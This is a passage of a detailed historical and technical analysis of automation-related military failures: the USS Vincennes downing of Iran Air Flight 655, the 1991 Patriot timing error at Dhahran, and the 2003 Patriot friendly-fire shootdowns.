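| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
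| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | USS Sides, a nearby frigate, gives a last warning on the civil distress frequency |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Vincennes launches; the first missile hits at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

One officer did suggest, correctly, that the aircraft might be commercial. At about 10:21 he jumped up and told Rogers, who raised his hand to show that he had heard.

The airliner's pilot answered none of the warnings. Some were addressed to an "unknown aircraft" on a given course and speed and others to an Iranian fighter, so he would have had to work out that they were meant for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, a separate investigation by the International Civil Aviation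 Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flying, found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner, and that Vincennes had no way to hear the pilot talk to controllers. The coded request was probably the one from Sides, which quoted the airliner's transponder code about a minute before the launch.

### A military reply from the airfield

An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, following an instruction that the published report omits. The more specific label, F-14, came from identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner's transponder was replying in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, with the code 6760 that the control tower had assigned. But at 10:20 the operator in charge of identification announced a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which American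 intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

He had read it from a separate indicator, which displayed replies from a chosen distance. When he selected an aircraft, the indicator set its range gate around the aircraft's position at that moment. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so the operator had to move it by hand. The tapes show that he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time, it flew several miles towards the ship while the gate stayed on the airfield.

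A military aircraft parked there could then have answered in the airliner's place. A transponder on the ground 47 miles away would normally be hard to receive, but that morning a layer of air near the sea formed a duct, which bends radio waves along the surface and carries them farther. Weather data and the ship's radar measurements confirm the duct.

The indicator in effect attributed any reply from inside the gate to the selected aircraft. This rule was mis-specified because it assumed that the aircraft was still inside the gate. Aegis's main computer used a stricter rule and attached a reply to a track only after correlating the two. It recorded Mode III for the whole flight and never Mode II. Another crew member interrogated the aircraft again after the F-14 report and also got only Mode III. By then the F-14 label had spread over the voice circuits, and somebody typed "F-14" next to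 the symbol on the large screen.

The stationary gate and the duct are well documented, but the source of the Mode II reply is inferred. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the findings, said the explanation was plausible but the source could not be verified. Fogarty also said the crew might have confused the reply with a Mode I reply from another Iranian aircraft, which Dotterway identifies as a C-130 transport. The C-130 took off just as the Vincennes fired its missiles, about four minutes after the F-14 report, so it could have caused the mistake only if its transponder was already on while it was on the ground.

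### One aircraft, two numbers

The ships shared their tracks over Link 11, an older data link than Link 16. Each track had a four-digit number, and each ship drew its numbers from its own block so that everyone could tell which ship had reported a track. Vincennes had 4400 to 4576 and Sides had 3400 to 3576.

Both ships detected the airliner at almost the same moment. Vincennes numbered it 4474. Sides numbered it 4130, which was outside its block of numbers, then dropped off the link briefly and reported the aircraft again as 4131. Aegis correctly matched the two ships' reports to one aircraft, kept 4131 as the common number, and returned 4474 to the stock of unused numbers. Engineers had designed the system to reuse numbers so that a ship could handle more tracks than it had numbers. The computer also had a hidden internal number for each object, and the airliner's internal number never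 changed. But Aegis did not alert the operators when it replaced the number they could see.

Rogers told Dotterway in an interview that the destroyer USS Spruance then happened to assign track number 4474 to an A-6, an American carrier-based attack aircraft that was descending and speeding up over the Gulf of Oman. HMS Manchester, a British ship, joined the link Vincennes was using and added the A-6's track to it.

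An operator who selected an aircraft's symbol on the screen got that aircraft's data, but one who typed a number got the data of whichever aircraft held that number at that moment. Rogers recalled that when the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked what 4474 was doing. By his account, an operator typed in the old number and got the data for the A-6, which was descending through 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

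The tapes support part of this story. At 10:22 an operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds, and the data show an aircraft at 11,900 feet flying at 448 knots. It was 110 miles to the southeast, while the airliner was about 20 miles to the north-northeast, flying at 360 knots. So the number had certainly been reassigned to another aircraft, and someone on Vincennes had looked at it. Only Rogers's account connects that check to his question. For his account to be right, the operator must also have overlooked the 110-mile distance on the same readout, and a single altitude reading can't show that an aircraft is descending.

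Fogarty concluded that the track numbers had not been mixed up, but his finding covers only 4131, which two aircraft never shared, and not Rogers's claim about 4474. A different ship reassigned 4474, so making Vincennes wait before reusing it might not have prevented the clash. A message telling the crew that 4474 had become 4131 would probably have been enough.

### What the large screens left out

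Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every track as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, and operators could add labels, maps and air routes. The screens could not show current altitude. To find it, a crew member had to select the aircraft and read a number on the small display at his own console. That display did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so he had to remember one altitude and compare it with the next.

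The altitude readings were easy to compare. The airliner gained 2,950 feet between 20 and 10 miles, so two readings taken half a minute apart would have differed by about 900 feet. But Rogers did not usually read the small display himself, because he thought his operators were better at it, and he had set his large screen to follow the gunboats. He learned about the aircraft mostly over a voice circuit that too many people were using. One of the ship's two guns had also jammed with a shell inside, and to keep the other on target, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

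The screen in front of Rogers's air-defence adviser showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. The airliner was about 3.4 miles from the centre, well inside the airway, but Rogers found that distance suspicious because the airliners he had watched before had kept to the middle.

### A recorded climb and a reported descent

The ship's radar and the altitude reports from the airliner's transponder both show a steady climb from take-off until the missile hit. Witnesses on Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing. On Vincennes, the tactical information coordinator began calling out a falling altitude when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away. Three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. Rogers ordered the launch 20 to 30 seconds after the first such call. In the same two minutes, the ship also correctly reported altitudes of 10,500 and 12,500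 feet.

Some of the testimony about a descent probably describes the airliner after the missile hit it. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and the ship reported that figure to headquarters the same day. The airliner did fall through that altitude on its way into the sea, 33 seconds after the hit.

That can't account for the calls before the launch. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had swapped distance and altitude on his readout, or had called out distances that others took for altitudes. The details fit this rather well. The coordinator remembered 11,000 feet until the aircraft was 11 miles away, then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. The crew heard that the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile, which is what "eleven, ten, nine" would suggest to someone expecting altitudes in thousands of feet. Nobody can confirm this explanation because there is no recording.

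The A-6 may also explain other things the operators remembered. One recalled that the aircraft peaked at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, but the airliner was then at 8,400 feet. The identification operator remembered a speed of 445 knots, which is closer to the 448 knots of the A-6, which held the old track number, 4474, than to the airliner's highest speed in the published data, 385 knots. Anyone who saw 11,900 feet for 4474 and then 10,000 feet for the airliner could reasonably have concluded that a single aircraft was descending.

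Dotterway also offers a weaker statistical argument. She plotted recorded altitude against distance and calculated the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line (1 or −1 is an exact fit). The coefficient was −0.293 with the single 4474 reading included and −0.997 without it. This confirms that the reading came from a different aircraft, which its distance and bearing had already shown, but not that the reading made the crew think Flight 655 was descending.

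### Stress, expectation and design

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised Fogarty in Bahrain, arriving after the formal hearings had closed. Drawing on their work, he concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have led the crew to distort what they saw. Once the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, he unconsciously made the data fit an attack, a process the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who should have checked him was inexperienced and not fully qualified for the post. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on his console but relied on what people he trusted were saying.

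The tapes strongly support one part of this explanation, because they show that the correct altitude was available on the consoles and the crew did not use it. This is roughly the opposite of automation bias. The crew also had reason to expect a military aircraft. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But the tapes cannot show what the coordinator was thinking. Stress could explain almost any mistake, so it is weak evidence for why he made this one.

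Dotterway replies that stress mattered less than the investigators thought, and that the crew failed chiefly because the system did not show them they were dealing with two aircraft. The recorded number change and the second aircraft support her account of how the system behaved, but her conclusion that this produced the reports of a descent is still an inference. The case against the design is stronger for the F-14 label, since a calm operator who forgot to move the gate could have received the same false reply. Still, a calmer crew might have dropped the label when the second check returned only Mode III.

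Sides is a useful but imperfect comparison with Vincennes. Two of its crew judged the aircraft to be a regular flight carrying pilgrims, and its captain decided it was no threat to his ship. He had noticed the aircraft's altitude of 11,000 feet and the absence of fighter radar signals. But unlike Vincennes, Sides was not in a gunfight, and the airliner was going to pass the ship rather than fly straight at it.

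The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and that it could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes and airways before. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his own computers. Crowe is right that correct data would not have proved the aircraft harmless. But Fogarty listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and the captain was told that the aircraft was descending when his ship's radar showed it climbing.

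All of them cleared the crew of culpable conduct. Crist issued a private letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for passing on unchecked information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Iran asked ICAO's governing council to condemn the attack and recognise it as an international crime. According to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), the council instead deplored the airliner's destruction as an accident resulting from "errors in identification of the aircraft".

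The US Department of Defense had found that Aegis worked as intended, but its investigators recommended design changes. Fogarty asked the Navy to add altitude to the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty also proposed that radio warnings quote the aircraft's transponder code, as Sides had done, but Crist rejected his wording because he considered an existing warning adequate. None of the published recommendations deals with the reuse of track numbers.

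## 1991: the timing error in the Patriot battery at Dhahran

At 8:32 p.m. on 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that American soldiers were using as a barracks. It killed 28 of them and injured about 100. *Scud Alert* (Kozaryn, 2001) reports that thirteen of the dead belonged to a single Army Reserve water purification detachment.

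Unlike the Vincennes crew, who had the correct data on their consoles but did not use them, the crew of Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting Dhahran's air base, never got the data. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that draws on reports in Aviation Week, they were expecting the missile because a unit further forward had tracked it as it flew past, but their own screen showed no target. Alpha did not fire. A second battery within range was out of operation, according to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*.

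### Predicting the next echo

Patriot's radar starts by searching with its whole beam. When an echo has the characteristics of a Scud, the computer sets a range gate where it expects the next echo. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), finding the object there confirms that it is a Scud, and the computer keeps tracking it. If the gate is empty, the computer drops the object as a false detection.

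The predicted position is the last position plus speed multiplied by elapsed time. If a missile flies at 2,000 metres per second and the radar scans again after one second, the centre of the gate should be 2,000 metres further along the missile's path. If the computer measures that second as 1.1 seconds, it puts the gate 200 metres too far ahead.

Patriot could not tolerate an error that large. GAO equates a shift of 55 metres with 20% of the gate, so the whole gate is about 275 metres long. At a shift of 50%, or 137 metres, the Scud is at the edge of the gate and the system stops tracking it. A Scud covers that distance in about 0.07 seconds.

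### One tenth in binary

Patriot's clock stored the time since the computer started as a whole number of tenths of a second. The computer multiplied this number by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The binary digits of one tenth, 0.000110011001100…, never end.

The computer's registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long. GAO's figures match a value of one tenth that stops 23 digits after the binary point. The missing digits are worth

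2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁸ + 2⁻²⁹ + … = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks. Multiplying by the loss per tick (0.00000009537 with more digits) gives 0.3433 seconds. After eight hours, or 288,000 ticks, the clock is off by only 0.0275 seconds. GAO lists the resulting shifts of the gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
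|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Dividing 687 metres by 0.3433 seconds gives a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere in the same report, GAO puts the Scud's speed at Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour, which is 1,676 metres per second and would give a shift of 575 metres. The higher speed is probably right. Iraq was firing the Al Hussein, an extended-range Scud, and *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf, gives its speed as 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second (about 1,980 to 2,195 metres per second). The missile was far outside the gate at either speed.

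### Two conversions in one program

The arithmetic has a gap, which a computer scientist pointed out in July 1992. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the clock errors should therefore have cancelled. If both pulse times are too small by the same tiny fraction, their difference is too small by that fraction as well:

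t₂(1 − 2⁻²⁰) − t₁(1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − 2⁻²⁰).

For pulses one second apart, this is an error of about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves two millimetres. The error is the same whether the computer has been running for an hour or a month.

Skeel made further inquiries and learned that the program contained two conversions. Programmers had written the original software some 20 years earlier, and engineers modified it several times during the Gulf conflict to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the engineers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an old-style time from a new-style one:

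t₂ − t₁(1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + t₁ × 2⁻²⁰.

The last term is the total error accumulated since start-up. After 100 hours it adds 0.3433 seconds to the elapsed time, so the computer puts the gate too far along the missile's path. The fault arose because only part of the program used the improved conversion. Either conversion would have been harmless if the program had used it everywhere.

GAO attributes the shift to the 24-bit conversion and the long running time. It does not mention the second routine, which is a little odd because its staff examined the program code themselves. The table of errors does not show which account is right, because both produce the same numbers. Skeel does not name his source, but his account is probably right because it explains why the errors failed to cancel and GAO's does not.

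The dates also show that the incomplete change must have been made in a version before the repair. Israeli crews had measured the shift by 11 February, and Alpha was still running without the repair that followed. Saǧlam instead treats the missing calls as a flaw in the attempt to fix the Dhahran problem.

Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, finds two design faults, the poor conversion and the use of time since start-up, and argues that correcting either would have been enough. Skeel's account slightly changes the second point, because time since start-up is safe to use if the program converts both values in the same way before subtracting them.

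No recording from Alpha exists to check this account against, because Patriot had no built-in recorder and American commanders had decided against portable ones, fearing they might shut the system down unexpectedly. Army investigators said they would never know the exact cause for certain but called the software fault the most likely explanation, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an Associated Press story based on Army documents. Early on, one senior officer told the press that the Scud had tumbled and was therefore outside the system's parameters, and Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*, passed on a magazine report that it had flown faster than the software allowed. The timing error has much better support than these explanations, since Israeli crews had measured the shift and GAO had found its cause in the code.

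### Built to run for a few hours

The Army originally intended Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. Crews were to move every few hours to avoid detection. Under those conditions, even the mixed conversions would have done little harm. After four hours, the gate would have been about 9 metres off for an aircraft flying at 670 metres per second. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions to guard cities and bases. Alpha had run 25 times as long, against a target three times as fast, so the error was about 75 times as large.

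Ladkin notes that GAO doesn't say whether the system's requirements stated a maximum running time. With a written limit, programmers could at least have tested the clock against it and put a warning on the operators' screen.

The people responsible for the software learned of the problem two weeks before the strike:

| Date (1991) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing a 20% shift of the gate after eight hours |
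| 16 February | The Army releases software that corrects the timing |
| 21 February | The project office warns users that "very long run times" can shift the gate, and says that a software change is on its way |
| 23 February | Tapes with the new software leave the United States |
| 24 February | The tapes reach Riyadh |
| 25 February | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 February | The new software reaches Dhahran |

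Army officials told GAO that the delay came from arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Saǧlam adds that the tapes did not have the highest delivery priority. Seven of the ten days between release and arrival passed before the tapes left the United States.

The warning of 21 February did not specify how many hours a battery could safely run. The office could have calculated this limit from the Israeli data with simple arithmetic, because the shift grows in proportion to running time. If eight hours produce a 20% shift, twenty hours produce a 50% shift, at which point Patriot cannot track a Scud. GAO found that officials never did this calculation. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. That presumption had some basis, since crews usually switched the computers off briefly after several hours, according to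 The Seattle Times.

The newspaper also reports that technicians considered the problem minor and sent no alert bulletins to the field. This conflicts with GAO's account of the 21 February message. GAO is the better source because it investigated later and gives the message's date and contents, though it does not report whether Alpha's crew saw it. Both accounts agree on the more important point, that nobody told the crews how long they could safely run the system.

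Alpha had been running for 100 hours at the time of the strike, so its run began at about 4:30 p.m. on 21 February, the day of the warning. The battery would have passed the twenty-hour mark around midday on the 22nd and been unable to track a Scud for the next three days. Iraq fired two Scuds at Dhahran before dawn on the 23rd, but the attack did not expose the fault. The Patriots did not engage one Scud because it was heading for empty ground, and the other broke up in flight.

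The programming error and the failure to tell crews how long they could safely run the system were separate mistakes. Correcting the error required writing new code, flying it across the world and shutting down each battery for an hour or two to install it. The office could have corrected the other mistake by adding one number to a message it was already sending. Crews could have worked safely with the faulty software if they had known the limit, but they were told only to avoid "very long run times" and had to guess what that meant. *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992), by the House Committee on Governmental Operations, found no fault with the troops who operated Patriot.

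### What a restart could have done

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A restart every eight hours would have kept the shift below 55 metres, with at most four and a half minutes of downtime a day, or about 0.3% of the time. A restart every four hours would have doubled the downtime but halved the largest shift, and was probably the better choice because Patriot tracks best when the target is in the middle of the gate. Saǧlam suggests a forced restart at fifteen hours, with two hours' notice so that the crew could choose a quiet moment. The shift could then reach 37.5%. He concedes that engineers would first have to test how well Patriot tracks with smaller shifts.

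The restarts had to follow a schedule, because a crew that waited for signs of trouble would have been too late. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded Alpha's battalion, watched on a monitor in his bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base, and he could see that Alpha was not tracking it. The missile was then some 16 to 20 seconds from the ground. *The Israeli Experience Operating Patriot in the Gulf War* (Pedatzur, 1992) reports that Patriot's radar normally picked up an Al Hussein at 90 kilometres. Even at that range, less than a minute remained before impact.

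Scheduled restarts were also risky. The other battery was out of operation, so if Alpha had been restarting when the Scud arrived, nobody could have engaged it. Restarting was still the better choice, and this decision was easier than most about whether to pause a system, because a restart would have interrupted cover for only ninety seconds, while without one the battery could not track a Scud at all.

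Giving operators more control over firing would not have helped at Dhahran. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes how Patriot units had already given operators more control after their computers fired more than 20 missiles at false targets in January. In manual mode, an operator can refuse to fire at a false target but cannot order a launch at a missile that the computer has dropped from the screen. An operator's veto is more useful against the kind of error Patriot made in 2003, when it classified allied aircraft as missiles.

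A restart would very probably have let Alpha track the Scud, but it might not have saved the soldiers. The House committee thought there was a strong case for hits on only 9% of the Scud warheads that Patriots engaged during the war. The Army claimed more, but had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed the warhead in only 25% of engagements. Many Scuds broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, as this one did, and Patriot had trouble telling the warhead from the debris.

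After the war the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times did not cause other faults.

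## 2003: Patriot batteries shoot down two allied aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot computers labelled two friendly aircraft as missiles, and crews shot both down. This was the opposite of the error at Dhahran in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to track a real missile. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both men aboard. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, on 24 March, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that he mistook for an enemy one.

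Iraq flew no aircraft during the war, so every plane above the batteries was friendly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The crews thought they were firing at missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no air-defence role in this war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. An order not to fire at aircraft would not have prevented the shootdowns, because the computers had misclassified both aircraft and showed them on the screens as missiles. Once a track is classified as an enemy missile, few people ask whether it is friendly.

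### The Tornado and the missile criteria

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF's board of inquiry. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when the Patriot hit. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired after the IFF interrogator received no reply.

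The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) adds that the aircraft was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. These figures are inconsistent, because covering 16 miles in a minute requires a speed of 960 miles per hour, which is well above the speed of sound and unlikely for a jet coming in to land. The one-minute decision time comes from the RAF inquiry and is better supported.

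Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. Limits wide enough to cover the slowest and fastest of these missiles, and the shallowest and steepest dives, also cover many aircraft. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent towards its base. The rule was mis-specified, much like rule 2 of the toy system, which labelled a returning fighter with a dead transponder as a missile. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Ministry did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't judge how much tighter they could safely have been.

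The rules of engagement allowed a crew to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and the inquiry found that they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The missing reply was one of the criteria for the missile label, and it then seems to have counted again as confirmation that the label was right.

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The RAF inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits when a real anti-radiation missile is approaching may lose its radar. The training covered generic threats rather than the specific ones in Iraq, and did not teach crews to recognise false alarms. The Times calls this crew inexperienced and the inquiry calls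 it fully trained, which can both be true because the inquiry criticised the content of the training.

### Why nobody received a reply

Ground crew checked the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 system before the engines started and found that it worked. A British unit with Rapier missiles, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, reported no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission.

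Early news reports blamed the dead crew for not switching on their IFF transponder, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). The inquiry rejected this. It had evidence that the navigator checked the switches at the right times, and it considered a failed power supply the most likely explanation. Some failures of this kind triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew could follow the procedures for flying with a failed transponder only if they knew about the fault, and the inquiry also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading. The commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted a warning for every type of failure and a live check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off.

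McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, asks why nobody noticed the missing replies hours or at least minutes earlier, since controllers commonly interrogate aircraft entering the airspace they manage. The inquiry left this question open. McCarthy suggests that the Rapier unit may have had a fault of its own, never sent an interrogation, or overlooked the missing reply, but nobody has publicly established which.

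The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy describes Mode 1 as a double-check on Mode 4, and the inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the failed power supply had cut power to the whole transponder, it would not have replied in either mode, and the missing codes would have made no difference.

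The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, publicly attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF inquiry, however, listed eight groups of contributory factors, several of them American, and Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. A working transponder would have prevented the shooting, but coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in the war, and if only one transponder in a hundred had failed, about 410 of those flights would have had no working transponder.

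### A battery on its own

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The crew therefore saw little beyond what their own radar detected. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. McCarthy adds that relaying a spoken question would probably have taken longer than the minute the crew had.

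Planners had also sent the Tornado towards the battery. Its pilot followed the published procedures for speed and height when returning to Ali Al Salem, but those procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles could reach. With better coordination, the aircraft might have taken another route.

### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, a Patriot battery locked its radar on an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times, which gives the fullest account. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery but hurt nobody. The newspaper describes the lock as preparation for a launch, but the Defense Science Board reports only that the aircraft fired on a battery its pilot believed was hostile. It is therefore uncertain whether the Patriot was about to shoot, or how its computer had labelled the F-16.

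A battery can use IFF to query an aircraft, but a pilot can't use it to ask whose radar is tracking him. Coyle thought the American pilot probably knew a missile radar had found him, may not have known it was a Patriot, and did the right thing. Much like the crew in Kuwait, he faced an apparent threat with no friendly answer and very little time. He hit a Patriot with an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the crew had feared. The Times reports that Iraq fired no such missiles during the war.

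### The F/A-18 and three reports of one aircraft

Lieutenant Nathan White had written home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main worries over Iraq, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April he and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, heading back to their carrier.

Central Command took 20 months to publish a summary of its investigation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the Information Coordination Center, the battalion's command post. The centre then designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also mistook the aircraft for a missile and decided that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. Operators at all three posts became "increasingly confident" that they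 were watching the same hostile missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

The second battery's report independently confirmed only that something was flying there. Its radar was separate from the first, so a fault inside one radar could not have produced both detections. But both batteries classified the object with the same kind of software, so an aircraft whose path fit the criteria for a missile on one computer may well have fit them on the other. According to the published account, the command post had no radar of its own and relied on what the batteries sent. It had already called the track a missile by the time the second battery reported.

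Suppose, using invented numbers, that a battery correctly labels 95% of real missiles and mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If the second battery's errors are unrelated to the first's, its agreement multiplies the odds of a real missile by 0.95 / 0.001, or 950. If it repeats the first battery's mistake half the time, because it applies the same rules to the same flight path, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. The operators apparently gave the second battery's report a weight of something like 950, when the right weight may have been closer to 1.9.

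The predicted impact point probably misled the operators too. The computer had classified the object as a ballistic missile and calculated that it would land at the battery's own position. This made the threat feel much more real, but the calculation relied on the classification that the operators needed to check.

Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. Riggs, a television reporter who had been with the battalion before the shooting, gives more detail, mostly from unnamed Army sources. According to them, an officer at the command post ordered the second battery, Echo, to activate its launchers, which set off an automated launch. The crew could have pressed a key to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south,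 another battery's screen then showed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data despite an order to launch, and held fire.

Riggs's sources are useful but not wholly reliable. They told him that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, but elsewhere in the same article he calls it a ballistic missile. Both official inquiries found that the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile or had misidentified it. Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. If so, investigators had to reconstruct this Patriot failure without a recording, as they had at Dhahran.

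*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News story, also reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but gives no details. The Washington Post does not mention this finding, only that Central Command did not think discipline was warranted.

The shooting can be seen as a failure of people or of automation, depending on the step examined. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, lists it as an example of fallible human judgement, and people at three posts accepted the label before one of them gave the order. But the computers supplied the label, and the published account mentions no source outside the Patriot network that contradicted it. The speed reading is the strongest reason to call this automation bias, and the case for that depends on Riggs's sources.

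### Postol's explanation for the false missiles

For weeks before the invasion, Patriot screens in Kuwait had shown missiles that did not exist. Riggs watched soldiers at a command post follow one of these false tracks until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly fired at an F/A-18. An Army briefing posted online by mistake also described false tracks at a battery in Jordan, and noted that Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait had not received this information.

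Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had exposed Patriot's poor results in 1991, suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that interference between neighbouring batteries caused these tracks. If a second radar of the same type is working nearby in the same mode, its pulse can bounce off an aircraft and reach the first radar, which processes it as a late echo of its own pulse. The first radar then shows the aircraft at a false distance, as the radar at Thule did with the moon.

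Let R₁ and R₂ be the aircraft's distances from the first and second radars, and let the second pulse leave t seconds after the first. With c as the speed of light, the first radar then shows a false object beyond the aircraft by

(c × t + R₂ − R₁) / 2.

In Postol's example the stray echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the true one. Light travels 30 km in that time, so the false object, or ghost, appears 15 km behind the aircraft on the same line of sight.

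Because that line slopes upwards, the ghost is also higher than the aircraft, and it moves differently. For example, a jet might fly level at 10 km, moving away from the radar at 250 metres per second. As its ground distance from the radar grows from 5 to 10 km, a ghost 15 km beyond it on the line sinks from 23.4 km to 20.6 km and travels at about 470 metres per second, which is faster than sound. This ghost is still rather slow for a ballistic missile and is moving away from the radar, but the delay between two radars can also drift, which changes the ghost's speed further. Postol calculates that at certain altitudes and distances, a ghost would closely match the path of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile.

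He adds in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that two of the interceptors made large course corrections to reach the aircraft. That would make sense if the computer had aimed them at a ghost several kilometres away. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, argues in the same article that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriots so close together.

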